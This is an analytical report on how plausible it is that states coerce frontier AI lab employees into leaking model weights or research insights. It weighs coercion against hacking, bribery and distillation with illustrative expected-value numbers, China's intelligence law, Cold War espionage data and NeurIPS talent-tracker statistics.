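# How plausible state coercion of frontier AI lab employees is

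## What coercing a lab employee would mean

State coercion of frontier AI lab employees is a government's use of threats to make someone who works at a frontier lab pass on its secrets or act against it. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. An obvious example is an engineer in California whose parents live in a country where the police can detain them. Such coercion is one of several forms of espionage, and states have long used similar methods, but frontier labs are a new target.

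### What a lab holds

A lab's most valuable single file is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, a rival who wants to reproduce a model needs the data, the techniques and a vast amount of computing power, which for OpenAI's GPT-4 came to thousands of years of work for a single processor. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer imposes on paying customers.

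Newer models have long overtaken the ones those figures describe, but the computing power used to train frontier models has kept growing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), puts the growth at about fivefold a year. Building a frontier model without theft therefore costs more than it did.

That later study concerns the other main target, algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. A stolen weight file gives its new owner a working model at once, while a stolen insight gives what the study calls a "generative advantage", because the thief can use a better training method on every later model. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival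 who had learned the method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose techniques are two years out of date is three halvings behind and needs about eight times the computing power to get the same result.

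Insights are also easier to take out of a lab unnoticed than frontier weights, which run to terabytes and so give the lab some chance of noticing a copy on its way out. A key idea may fit into a few sentences, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the transformer, the design under today's language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party. It is less clear how much a state could do with such a leak. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto argued that a thief can quickly put AI to new use because it is code, whereas in chip-making a thief must still build the hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that a training recipe is of little use without computing power, data and engineers, though its holder could pass it to someone who has them, and that some insights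 go stale within weeks. These limits are serious for a poor state but matter much less for a government with its own AI industry.

A state might also want a lab's plans, such as what it will train next and how soon. Or it might want an employee to sabotage the lab's work by spoiling a training run or leaving a flaw in the code. Both RAND studies concern theft and deal with sabotage only in passing, so there is less analysis of it to draw on. A state might also want information that helps it get more information. *Safeguarding Academia*, a bulletin that the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) published in August 2025, lists passwords and employee data among the things foreign services may seek from universities. At a lab, employee data would help a service work out whom to approach next.

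### Coercion and the other routes

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm to them or to people they care about. The person doing the threatening may be an official or someone acting for one, and the harm may be legal or illegal in the country where it would happen. What makes the act coerced is that the employee does it to avoid the harm. A state has other ways to the same goods:

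- Recruitment means getting someone to act willingly, for money, status, a job or out of conviction. NCSC describes a government-backed centre in China that offered a materials expert at a US government laboratory subsidised housing, free education for the family and $550,000 a year for research.
- Placement means sending someone who already works for a state to get a job at the target. Russia did the university version of this between 2018 and 2020, when its operative posed as a Brazilian graduate student at Johns Hopkins.
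- Deception leaves the employee unaware of whom they are helping. A consulting firm may hide its real client, or a friendly stranger at a conference may steer a conversation towards unpublished work, which counterintelligence officers call elicitation.
- Hacking goes through the lab's systems and needs no employee's agreement, though it often exploits an employee's mistake.
- Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It needs no access to the weights, and someone with an ordinary customer account can attempt it.

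An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it against the employer's interest, willingly or not, so the term covers people who were recruited, planted or coerced. Some sources separate these groups. Axios distinguishes spies who pose as employees from employees whom authoritarian home countries pressure into spying. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its summary of RAND's catalogue of attacks, lists extortion and bribes as separate items under human intelligence. NCSC makes less of a distinction, warning that foreign adversaries can have trusted insiders "manipulated and coerced". A count of insider incidents therefore does not show how many employees were coerced.

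### Three hard cases

A university in an employee's country of birth might offer them a professorship and a laboratory, with the recruiter adding that the nation needs its scientists back. This is recruitment, however strong the emotional pull, provided that nothing bad happens to anyone if the employee declines. (Joining a foreign talent programme is not in itself illegal in the United States, as NCSC notes, although stealing for one is.) It becomes coercion if the recruiter has power over something the employee or their family already has, and the employee expects that declining would mean losing it, for example that their father's pension would stop.

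A friendly request from an official who mentions the employee's parents is harder to classify. Suppose a consular officer asks an engineer for a short description of a project and remarks that her parents are well and that someone from the local government visited them last week. He has made no explicit threat, but the request is coercive if he means her to understand that their welfare depends on her answer. The same remark from a cousin would not be a threat, because a cousin doesn't have the state's power behind him. But outsiders cannot observe what an official means, and some officials are only making small talk. An engineer who goes to her employer can report only a polite conversation, and one who gives in may look to a prosecutor like a volunteer. A scarcity of recorded threats is therefore weak evidence that threats are rare. The same vagueness also allows a person who sold secrets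 for money to claim afterwards to have been afraid.

The third case is a willing helper whom the state threatens when he tries to stop. What he did before the threat was recruitment, and what he does because of it is coerced, so it makes sense to classify each act rather than the person. Paying someone can also give the state a hold over him that it lacked before, because he now has past conduct to hide. A state that has no relatives of his to threaten may be able to coerce him this way, though more slowly.

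### What gives a state a hold

A state could coerce a lab employee with methods familiar from other kinds of espionage and repression. The most discussed is pressure through relatives, since a government that controls where someone's parents or siblings live can affect their jobs, liberty and safety. It can also threaten a flat or business the employee owns there, refuse to renew a passport, or stop someone from leaving after a visit to a dying grandparent. Personal secrets, such as an affair, a debt or an old offence, can be used against anyone. Some states also legally require their citizens to assist the intelligence services. Threats against relatives are frightening enough that private individuals use them too. NCSC describes a student from China in Boston who threatened to report a fellow student, who had posted pro-democracy fliers, to the security services so that they could target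 her family.

China's *National Intelligence Law* (National People's Congress, 2017, amended 2018) is the standard example of a legal duty to help intelligence agencies. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets the agencies require such help, and Article 10 lets them work at home and abroad. Under Article 28, a person who obstructs intelligence work risks dismissal, a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

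Sources disagree about how far the law reaches beyond China. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese policing, argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that it shifted citizens' duties from "defense" to "offense": earlier legislation obliged them to help stop foreign spies, and the new law obliged them to help China's own. He noted that the law gives no right to refuse and leaves "obstruct" undefined, so merely failing to help might count. He also thought that Article 7's duty on individuals covers only Chinese citizens. According to Hanna Carlsson of the Swedish National China Centre, in *Kinas underrättelselag* (China's intelligence law, 2025), the duty also applies to citizens living abroad. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), makes the broadest claim, that the duty binds "all Chinese everywhere". The law's text does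 not support this, because it imposes the duty on citizens, which excludes US citizens of Chinese descent.

The narrow reading also has some support. The duty holds only "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires respect for human rights. Article 11, which sets out what the agencies collect, concerns foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security, which is a poor fit for the design of a language model. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that Huawei's staff outside China fall outside the law's territorial jurisdiction. Much of the Western commentary also rests on translations. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling warned in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) that it was working literally from an English version and was not interpreting the law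 as Chinese domestic law. Even a US government warning is more modest than the popular account. NCSC (2023) wrote that China's security laws "may" compel Chinese nationals whom US firms employ in China.

The legal dispute matters less to a lab employee in San Francisco than its prominence suggests. As Carlsson herself points out, the law confirmed existing practice, because people in China had little means of resisting the security services before 2017 and have little now. She adds that it is not safe to assume a foreign passport protects someone abroad, since the services can also press them through family or property in China. What matters most is the employee's own guess about what would happen to their family. The statute may make a request sound more official, and it gives an employee who wants to refuse one more thing to worry about. Fifteen days in a cell is no great threat to an employee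 who never goes back to China, unless their brother could be detained instead.

### Which states, and which employees

The definition isn't specific to China. NCSC calls China's espionage effort against the United States the broadest and most persistent, but its examples also include Cuban, Russian and Iranian operations. Any government that can hurt someone a lab employee cares about has the means to coerce that employee, and an allied government might do so if it wanted the technology enough.

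A state could also coerce employees who are not immigrants. It could threaten anyone whose close relatives live under its control, for example. Being born abroad makes this more likely but doesn't settle it, since an immigrant's whole family may have moved to Texas and a colleague born in Ohio may have in-laws in Moscow. A state could also blackmail someone over a secret, wherever they were born. Being vulnerable to coercion is not evidence of disloyalty, and an employee who is coerced is the victim of a crime. NCSC insists on a similar distinction when it says that its concern is with China's government, and that Chinese people and Chinese Americans are often among that government's victims. Blanket suspicion can also give employees a reason to hide threats, because they may expect to lose their jobs for admitting to them.

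### Three questions inside "plausible"

Whether coercion is plausible depends on three things: would a state try it, would the employee comply, and would compliance yield anything of value?

A state will try to coerce a lab employee only if threats look better than its other options, or worth adding to them. The employee can comply, refuse, stall, tell the employer or the FBI, or hand over outdated material and hope nobody can tell. What the state gains depends on what the employee can access and whether the recipients can use it.

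The three probabilities multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one employee in five gives in to a threat and that one in four of those can deliver something useful. Each attempt then has a one in twenty chance of success. If the outcomes were independent, a state that approached ten people would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But if half of those who refuse report the approach, the chance that all ten attempts stay secret is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Modest changes to these guesses change the results a lot, and an analyst who thinks coercion likely may disagree with a sceptic on only one of the three questions.

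## Why a state would threaten staff instead of hacking, paying or copying

A simple formula puts threats side by side with a state's other ways of getting the same thing. For each route,

net value = chance of success × value of the prize − cost − chance of exposure × damage if exposed

The prize is what the state would gain if the attempt succeeded. Cost covers the money, staff and time the attempt takes. Damage covers the consequences if the attempt is exposed, such as arrests, sanctions or a worse reputation. Writing the choice out this way shows how much each assumption matters, though intelligence services may never make this calculation and outsiders can't know the true numbers.

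### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the state. All the numbers here are invented.

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of exposure | Damage if exposed | Net value | Net value if hacking and paying succeed only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 10 | 22 | −3 |
| Paying | 0.25 | 5 | 0.3 | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Threats | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 3 | 3 |

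Hacking, for example, comes to 0.3 × 100 − 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 22. Threats cost the least to make, since the state already controls the police who would carry them out, but they are discovered more often and do more damage when discovered. Their expected damage of 15 offsets most of their expected gain of 20.

The last column shows what happens if labs harden their networks and pay staff so well that few would take a bribe. A state should then expect hacking and paying to leave it worse off, and threats rank first, although nothing about them has changed. This is the substitution argument for taking coercion seriously, which holds that closing the easier routes pushes a determined state towards a nastier one.

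On these numbers, threats overtake hacking and paying only if the defences are very good. Hacking beats threats if it works more than 11 per cent of the time, and paying does if it works more than 14 per cent of the time. The margin for threats is also thin, and disappears if running a threatened agent costs 5 instead of 2, or if the prize is worth 85 instead of 100.

A state can use several methods at once. If hacking works 30 per cent of the time, adding threats raises the chance of at least one success from 0.3 to 0.44. With success valued at 100, that gain is worth 14, which is less than the 17 the state loses in effort and expected damage by making threats. If hacking works only 5 per cent of the time, adding threats raises the chance from 0.05 to 0.24, a gain worth 19, which is slightly more than the 17. So even a state with no scruples would do best to hold back threats until its other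 methods were failing.

### Coerced agents and willing ones

The literature on handling spies gives reasons to expect threats to succeed rarely. Western intelligence officers have long sorted spies' motives into money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego (MICE). In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal, Burkett (2013) wrote that coerced people "rarely make ideal agents". They are angry, do just enough to avoid punishment, and may double-cross or even attack their handler. CIA training discourages coercion. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney and Irvin (2016) call it the least reliable way to recruit, because the agent wants to escape punishment rather than please the handler, and is likely to break free as soon as possible.

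Burkett's account of Aldrich Ames shows how a state can gain an insider's cooperation without threats. Ames, a CIA officer in debt, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000. Taking the money gave the KGB enough to blackmail him, but KGB officer Victor Cherkashin told him that his safety was the KGB's only concern and asked whom it should protect him from. Ames wrote a list of names and kept spying for nine years.

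The usual complaints about coerced agents count heavily against using threats to get know-how, but much less against using them to get model weights. Algorithmic insights lose value quickly, so a state needs a source who keeps supplying them and who volunteers things the handler wouldn't know to ask about. A resentful source can leave out a crucial detail of a training method, and the recipients may find out only after wasting a lot of computing power. Model weights need to be delivered only once, and the recipients can test them by running the model.

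Burkett also notes, as a counter-example, that the FBI and other US law enforcement agencies regularly coerce informants by offering them a choice between jail and cooperation. The police can do this because they have lasting power over the informant. A CIA officer meeting a foreign official abroad usually has no such power, so the agency's low opinion of coercion may partly reflect its own working conditions. A government with a lab employee's parents under its control falls between these cases, because it has lasting power over the family, but US law protects the employee, who can call the FBI.

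Historical data are broadly consistent with the doctrine. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) covers 139 cases of Americans whom the US government charged with spying. Money was the main motive in 55.4 per cent and ideology in 23.7 per cent. Only four cases resulted from blackmail, in 1951, 1960, 1970 and 1984. Taylor and Snow thought novelists had vastly overrated the sexual "honey trap". But their data cover only spies who got caught, and most of the Americans the KGB dealt with probably had no close relatives under Soviet control, so the data are weak evidence of how often threats against relatives work.

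East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, are a better test because they could damage the life of almost anyone they approached at home. According to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs found that informers were motivated mainly by political ideals, that money played a minor role and that blackmail was rare. *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*, from Germany's federal archive, lists fear of reprisals among the motives, alongside conviction, a sense of duty and hope of advantage. The two findings are compatible, because informers may fear reprisals without anyone having threatened them, and a state that people already fear may not need to make threats. The Stasi's example suggests that even a state with enormous power over people gets most of its help from willing people, though stealing from an AI lab is a bigger thing to ask than reporting on a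 neighbour.

### Do better networks push spies towards people?

*Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), a paper from INSA, a US association for the intelligence community and its contractors, says that adversaries have turned increasingly to human-enabled theft as American cyber defences have strengthened over the last decade. It gives no figures for this shift. The human methods it names are recruitment and placement, so even if INSA is right that better network security pushes states towards using people, the paper gives no evidence that states go on to threaten them. INSA also cites recent Chinese hacks of US telecoms companies, which suggest that hacking still works well against large, well-funded targets.

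*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper by the US think tank SCSP, notes that human sources can get into networks with no outside connection and learn of discussions that technical spying can't reach. But isolated networks are more typical of weapons laboratories than of AI labs. A company that sells access to its models over the internet has to keep the weights on machines that serve the public, so it can't simply disconnect them from the internet.

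Hackers and insiders can also work together. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Mahmood (2026) said that insiders can tell hackers where to aim and help cover their tracks. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a 2025 survey of Chinese economic espionage by a US technology policy think tank, describes such a case at a French aerospace company. Officers from a provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security gave malware to an employee in the company's Suzhou office, who put it on the company's computers. Better outer defences make this kind of help more valuable. Because the task is brief and well defined, a state could also get it from a frightened person more easily than years of devoted spying.

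The weakest assumption in the worked example is that threats keep their success rate of 0.2 while everything else gets harder. Limiting who can copy a model and monitoring for unusual access hinders both bribed and threatened employees, since both use the same access. If such controls halve the success rate of threats to 0.1, the net value of threats falls to −7 and they become the worst route. The substitution argument is therefore strongest for a lab that has secured itself against outsiders but not against its own staff. That is quite plausible for algorithmic insights because, as Mahmood points out, trade secrets are hard to protect when so many engineers, researchers and support staff need them for their work.

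AI may reverse the trend towards human sources. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026 by the US and UK career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns and says that China is expected to have an equally good one within months. If such models make it easier to break into computers, hacking could quickly recover as an option. In the worked example, hacking overtakes threats again if its success rate rises from 0.05 to just 0.12. But defenders will have such models too, and American labs will have the best ones earlier, so the net effect is hard to predict.

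SCSP expects AI to also help spies search large datasets for potential agents and rank them by access, motivation and vulnerability. This would probably help with bribery more than with threats, because finding an engineer with gambling debts takes research, while a government already knows who its citizens' parents are and where they live.

### What high pay changes

Many of the Americans who sold secrets in the Cold War needed the money. Taylor and Snow found that 71 per cent of the enlisted military personnel among them spied solely for money, often to pay debts. The sums were mostly small. Of the spies whose payments are known, 17 received between $10,000 and $100,000 and only four received more than $1 million. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop who was in serious financial trouble, offered stealth technology for $25,000 to a man who was actually from the FBI.

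A researcher with a large shareholding in a frontier lab would be much harder to bribe. Suppose she would lose $10 million in shares if caught, and she puts the chance of being caught at 30 per cent. A bribe would have to exceed $3 million to cover the expected loss of the shares, without counting the risk of prison or damage to her career. The $550,000 a year that a Chinese centre offered a US government scientist, in NCSC's example, would fall far short of that.

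But $3 million is a trivial sum for a government, given that training a frontier model already cost up to $200 million several years ago. High pay mainly reduces the number of people who could be tempted by a modest sum or because they are in debt. It also protects a lab unevenly, since contractors, recent hires and support staff may hold few shares or none, and some of them have access worth paying for.

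States can also offer more than a salary. ITIF attributes the insider thefts in its survey to patriotism or profit, and several of its cases involve career ambitions in China. Xiaorong You, a Coca-Cola engineer, joined a scheme in which Chinese grants worth millions of dollars supported a company she partly owned. A founder's stake or a laboratory of one's own can compete with shares in an American company, and an employee who believes in the cause may help without any reward.

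High pay also makes threats somewhat less effective. A well-paid employee has more to lose by giving in, and can afford a lawyer or a house in California for her parents. But her parents may not want to move, and the government may not let them leave. High pay therefore weakens bribery much more than it weakens threats, and I expect this part of the substitution argument to hold up best.

### Exposure, and who bears the damage

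The exposure rate for threats assumes, as before, that a fifth of threatened employees give in and half of the rest report the approach. If half of those who comply are later found out, the rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Employees who fear for their families may well keep quiet even when they refuse. If only a quarter of those who refuse report the approach, exposure drops to 0.3 and the net value of threats rises from 3 to 9. That is still lower than the net value of hacking or paying at their original success rates, but it makes threats a clearly worthwhile fallback.

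The damage to a state from exposed hacking is harder to judge. It is usually small, because the hackers can stay at home, but pressure does seem to have some effect. ITIF recounts that the United States indicted five Chinese military hackers in 2014, and that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2015 not to support commercial cyber theft. The security company FireEye counted 60 network compromises by China-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. However, the hackers may have become better at hiding, as one analyst warned at the time, and later indictments describe campaigns that ran until 2018.

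Intelligence officers risk arrest when they travel to recruit sources. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation through an invitation to lecture and then arranged to meet him in Europe. Belgian authorities arrested Xu when he arrived, and he became the first officer of the ministry to stand trial in the United States. Threatening an employee's relatives in China avoids this risk, because the police can visit them without anyone crossing a border.

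The greater harm to a state like China is probably the effect of exposure on its diaspora. Beijing has spent decades trying to bring scientists home. When its Thousand Talents Program drew American scrutiny, it removed the list of members from the internet and, as ITIF describes, carried on under another name, which suggests that it cares about keeping such offers attractive. News that the police had detained a lab researcher's father would reach many of the people it hopes to attract. If 1,000 researchers were considering a return and the news put off 3 per cent of them, the state would lose 30 willing experts by coercing one researcher.

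That estimate could easily be wrong, and it may even have the wrong sign. Many emigrants already know how the security services treat the families of dissidents, so one more case may not change many minds. Some might decide that their families would be safer if they went home. If American employers responded by treating every Chinese-born researcher as a suspect, they would drive some back to China, and their return would offset some of the damage to Beijing.

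The people who decide to make a threat may also not suffer its consequences. China's Ministry of State Security has provincial departments and municipal bureaus, and Xu worked for the Jiangsu department. A local office gets credit for a success, while much of the damage from a scandal falls on diplomats and on the agencies that recruit scientists. If the office bears only a third of the damage, threats are worth 13 to it instead of 3. Hacking and paying gain much less under the same assumption, rising to 24 and 18. Coercion that would be a poor choice for the country can therefore still look attractive to an ambitious officer whose superiors don't know about it.

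### Distillation and the other ways to catch up

A state's AI industry can learn a lot from American models without an insider or a break-in. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says competitors can use this method, called distillation, to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but in September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made similar claims, naming six Chinese companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies thought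 the Chinese government was likely aware of it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

Distillation costs the state almost nothing because private companies do the work and pay for it. Those companies have so far faced few consequences when exposed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, but Washington had yet to take punitive action against the companies, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times in November 2026. China defends distillation as a standard technique.

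The value of distillation is disputed. Mahmood argues that Chinese models' steady lag behind American ones is a sign of distillation, since independent invention would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. A steady lag would also appear if Chinese companies learned from published research or got each generation of chips late, so it is weak evidence, and Mahmood himself says that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. It also reported that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

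Even a partial substitute reduces what a theft would add. If distillation already delivers 30 of the 100 points, 70 remain to be gained, and threats are worth 0.2 × 70 − 17 = −3. With these invented numbers, any free source that supplies more than 15 points gives threats a negative expected value. The remaining value comes from what distillation can't supply, such as the weights themselves, unreleased models, the lab's plans, and the chance to sabotage its work.

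If labs manage to stop distillation, states will again have more to gain from other routes. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct distillation attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that companies that buy up other people's conversations with a model are much harder to catch. Labs seem unlikely to stop distillation completely, so it should continue to meet some of the demand for stolen secrets.

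States can also hire people, including those who stay abroad. A researcher who returns home voluntarily brings years of experience and is glad to explain it, unlike a threatened employee. ITIF describes how a state-controlled Chinese company obtained DuPont's process for making a white pigment through a California consultant who had hired former DuPont employees. The company signed contracts with him for $6.2 million and $17.8 million, after DuPont had asked $75 million for a licence in the 1990s. This was also theft, and the consultant received a 15-year sentence, but the company didn't need to threaten anyone.

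A state can also use what companies publish. Meta and Nvidia release the weights of some of their models, so anyone can download them, and useful techniques often appear in papers. Chinese companies give away most of their best models, which are good enough that American companies such as Airbnb use them. A government that mainly wants AI for its factories and offices already has it. It might still want to steal whatever makes the best American models better than the open ones.

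### What the American lead is worth

80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models are currently six and a half months behind, and Mahmood cites an average of seven. A model stolen on its release day would therefore put China at most six or seven months ahead of what its own companies would have built, minus the time it took to put the model to use.

If the prize grows in proportion to the lead, and a lead of six and a half months is worth 100, then a lead of 13 months makes the prize worth 200 and threats worth 23. Hacking and paying, still with a success rate of 0.05, would be worth 2 and −1. With a lead of three months, the prize would be worth about 46 and threats −8. The value of threats depends strongly on the size of the prize because most of their downside is the damage from exposure, which stays the same however much the state stands to gain.

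The value of a theft may not be proportional to the size of the lead, however. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that every month counts. If being first matters a great deal, stealing half a year's progress is worth more to a state that would take the lead than to one that would still be two years behind. A state far behind may also lack the computing power to use what it steals. Theft could therefore be worth most to a close rival, which is roughly China's position.

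The current gap seems to favour stealing weights over stealing insights. If better techniques still halve the computing power needed every eight months, six and a half months of progress in technique is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, so stolen techniques would make up only a small part of the difference. Chinese developers have had to get more out of fewer chips, so they may not be six months behind in technique.

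Stealing a model's weights means the thief doesn't have to train the model, and that saving may soon matter more. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced further restrictions on chip sales to China. If those restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models than to run them, finished models will become more valuable. A coerced employee could hand over a finished model even with little willingness to help.

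## How many frontier AI researchers come from abroad

The calculations so far assumed that a state had someone to threaten. Labs don't publish how many of their employees have family in countries such as China or Iran, and they may not know. The closest public evidence comes from talent trackers, datasets in which several groups have recorded where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference earned their first degrees and where they work now. Trackers give a rough idea of how many top researchers in the United States come from countries whose governments might threaten their families, but they are a much poorer guide to who works at OpenAI or Anthropic.

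### How a talent tracker works

The best-known tracker of AI talent came from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago that closed in 2025. It used papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo drew 186 papers at random from the 2022 conference and listed all 867 authors. It then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for each author's first university, graduate school and current employer, and noted which country each institution was in.

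The tracker's "country of origin" is the country of a person's first degree. MacroPolo calculated the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States as the share of authors at US institutions whose first degree was from China. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a PhD at Stanford and joined Google therefore counts as Chinese-origin, as does a Tsinghua graduate still working on a PhD at Stanford. Someone who grew up in Beijing but went to college in Boston counts as American. Degrees from Hong Kong count as Chinese.

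MacroPolo reported a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its estimates for the whole conference, and warned that the margin is larger for subgroups. Researchers at US institutions are one such subgroup.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, has since continued the series with *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), for which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Their data came from OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers to the conference and enter their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang processed the data with AI coding tools, and people checked the results. Their sample is more than ten times the size of MacroPolo's, but it isn't random, because it leaves out everyone whose career history was incomplete.

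### Researchers at US institutions

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the original MacroPolo tracker's figures for 2019, when 31 per cent of authors at US institutions had a first degree from the United States and 27 per cent had one from China. For 2022, MacroPolo put the American share at 37 per cent and the Chinese share at 38 per cent. The two countries' combined share therefore rose from 58 per cent to the 75 per cent reported in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

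*China is winning the AI talent race* (The Economist, 2026) applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers with almost 4,000 authors. It found that about 35 per cent of those at American institutions had a first degree from China, and about the same share had one from the United States. Carnegie's figures for the same conference are nearly identical. *AI टैलेंट की जंग* (the battle for AI talent), a report on the study in the Indian newspaper Jagran, gives the breakdown for the 3,514 people in the sample who worked in the United States.

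| Conference | Study | Authors in sample | First degree from China | First degree from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 27% | 31% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 38% | 37% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | almost 4,000 | about 35% | about 35% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 35.7% | 34.5% |

*The last three columns give the size of the whole sample and the shares among authors at US institutions.*

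The 2025 figure is the most solid of the three, since two groups using different samples got the same result. It is harder to tell whether the Chinese share has risen or fallen since 2022. The change from MacroPolo's 38 per cent to 35 per cent looks like a small fall, but the Carnegie Endowment reports a rise of 4 points over the same period, so its own 2022 figure must be about 32 per cent.

Raw counts in a report by the news agency Yonhap support this. According to *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (세계일보), Carnegie's 2022 sample included 1,460 graduates of Chinese universities. They made up 46.3 per cent of the sample, and 31.8 per cent of these graduates worked in the United States. That implies a sample of about 3,150 people, of whom about 1,450 worked in the United States, and about 464 of those, or 32 per cent, had Chinese first degrees. Carnegie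 therefore seems to have used a different and larger sample for 2022 than MacroPolo's 867 authors.

MacroPolo's estimate of 38 per cent has a margin of error above 7 points, so the true figure could be 32. The Chinese share probably rose after 2019 and has been around a third or slightly more since 2022. Headlines about a surge or an exodus since 2022 are based on differences of a few points between samples.

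Despite this stability, China is producing far more top researchers than it did in 2022 and keeping most of the additional ones. The Carnegie Endowment found that 57 per cent of all the authors it traced at NeurIPS 2025 had a first degree from China, up from 46 per cent in 2022. Of those graduates, 69 per cent now work in China, up from 57 per cent, and only 21 per cent work in the United States.

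Recent American visa policy may not have affected these numbers yet. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, an Indian news agency's report on the same study, cautions that many of these researchers decided to move to America years before the latest restrictions and research cuts. The share could fall later in the decade as fewer new foreign students reach the job market. That would affect labs slowly, since their current foreign employees arrived under the old rules.

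About a third of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked at US institutions, and about 35 per cent of those, or roughly 3,000 people, had first degrees from Chinese universities.

### Other countries

About two-thirds of the authors working in the United States took their first degree abroad, and almost half of those took it outside China, though most public discussion concerns China. Jagran reports that 285 people, or 8.1 per cent of the researchers in the United States, took their first degree in India. Subtracting the Chinese, American and Indian shares leaves about 22 per cent, or some 760 people, for all other countries. In 2019 the Indian and European shares were 11 per cent each.

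Of the 411 Indian-educated authors Carnegie traced, 69 per cent work in the United States, compared with 21 per cent of the Chinese-educated ones. If the Indian government wanted to pressure researchers at American companies, it would therefore find much of India's best AI talent in the United States.

Iran is a smaller but perhaps more worrying example. China Banking News, reporting on MacroPolo's first tracker, said 3 per cent of the authors worldwide came from Iran in 2019, the same share as from Israel and just below Britain's. In a sample of 675 that is about 20 people, too few to estimate how many of them worked in the United States. The article doesn't list Russia. As the first section mentioned, the Iranian and Russian governments have both run intelligence operations against the United States, and either could find someone to threaten even among a small group of emigrants.

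These shares are a bad guide to which states are dangerous. A researcher from France or Canada counts as foreign just as one from Iran does, but French and Canadian courts would usually stop the police from detaining a researcher's parents to put pressure on her. Britain has more researchers abroad than most countries but is unlikely to coerce them. The number of emigrants matters less than how much power a government has over the relatives who stayed behind, whether it is willing to use that power, and whether it could use a stolen model. Iran may have the power and the willingness but little ability to use a stolen model, while China has the power and could use the model.

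### What is known about the labs themselves

There are few public statistics on the staff of frontier labs. The Economist examined the 483 people OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and found that 15 per cent (about 72 people) had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The 483 included marketing, design and leadership staff as well as AI researchers.

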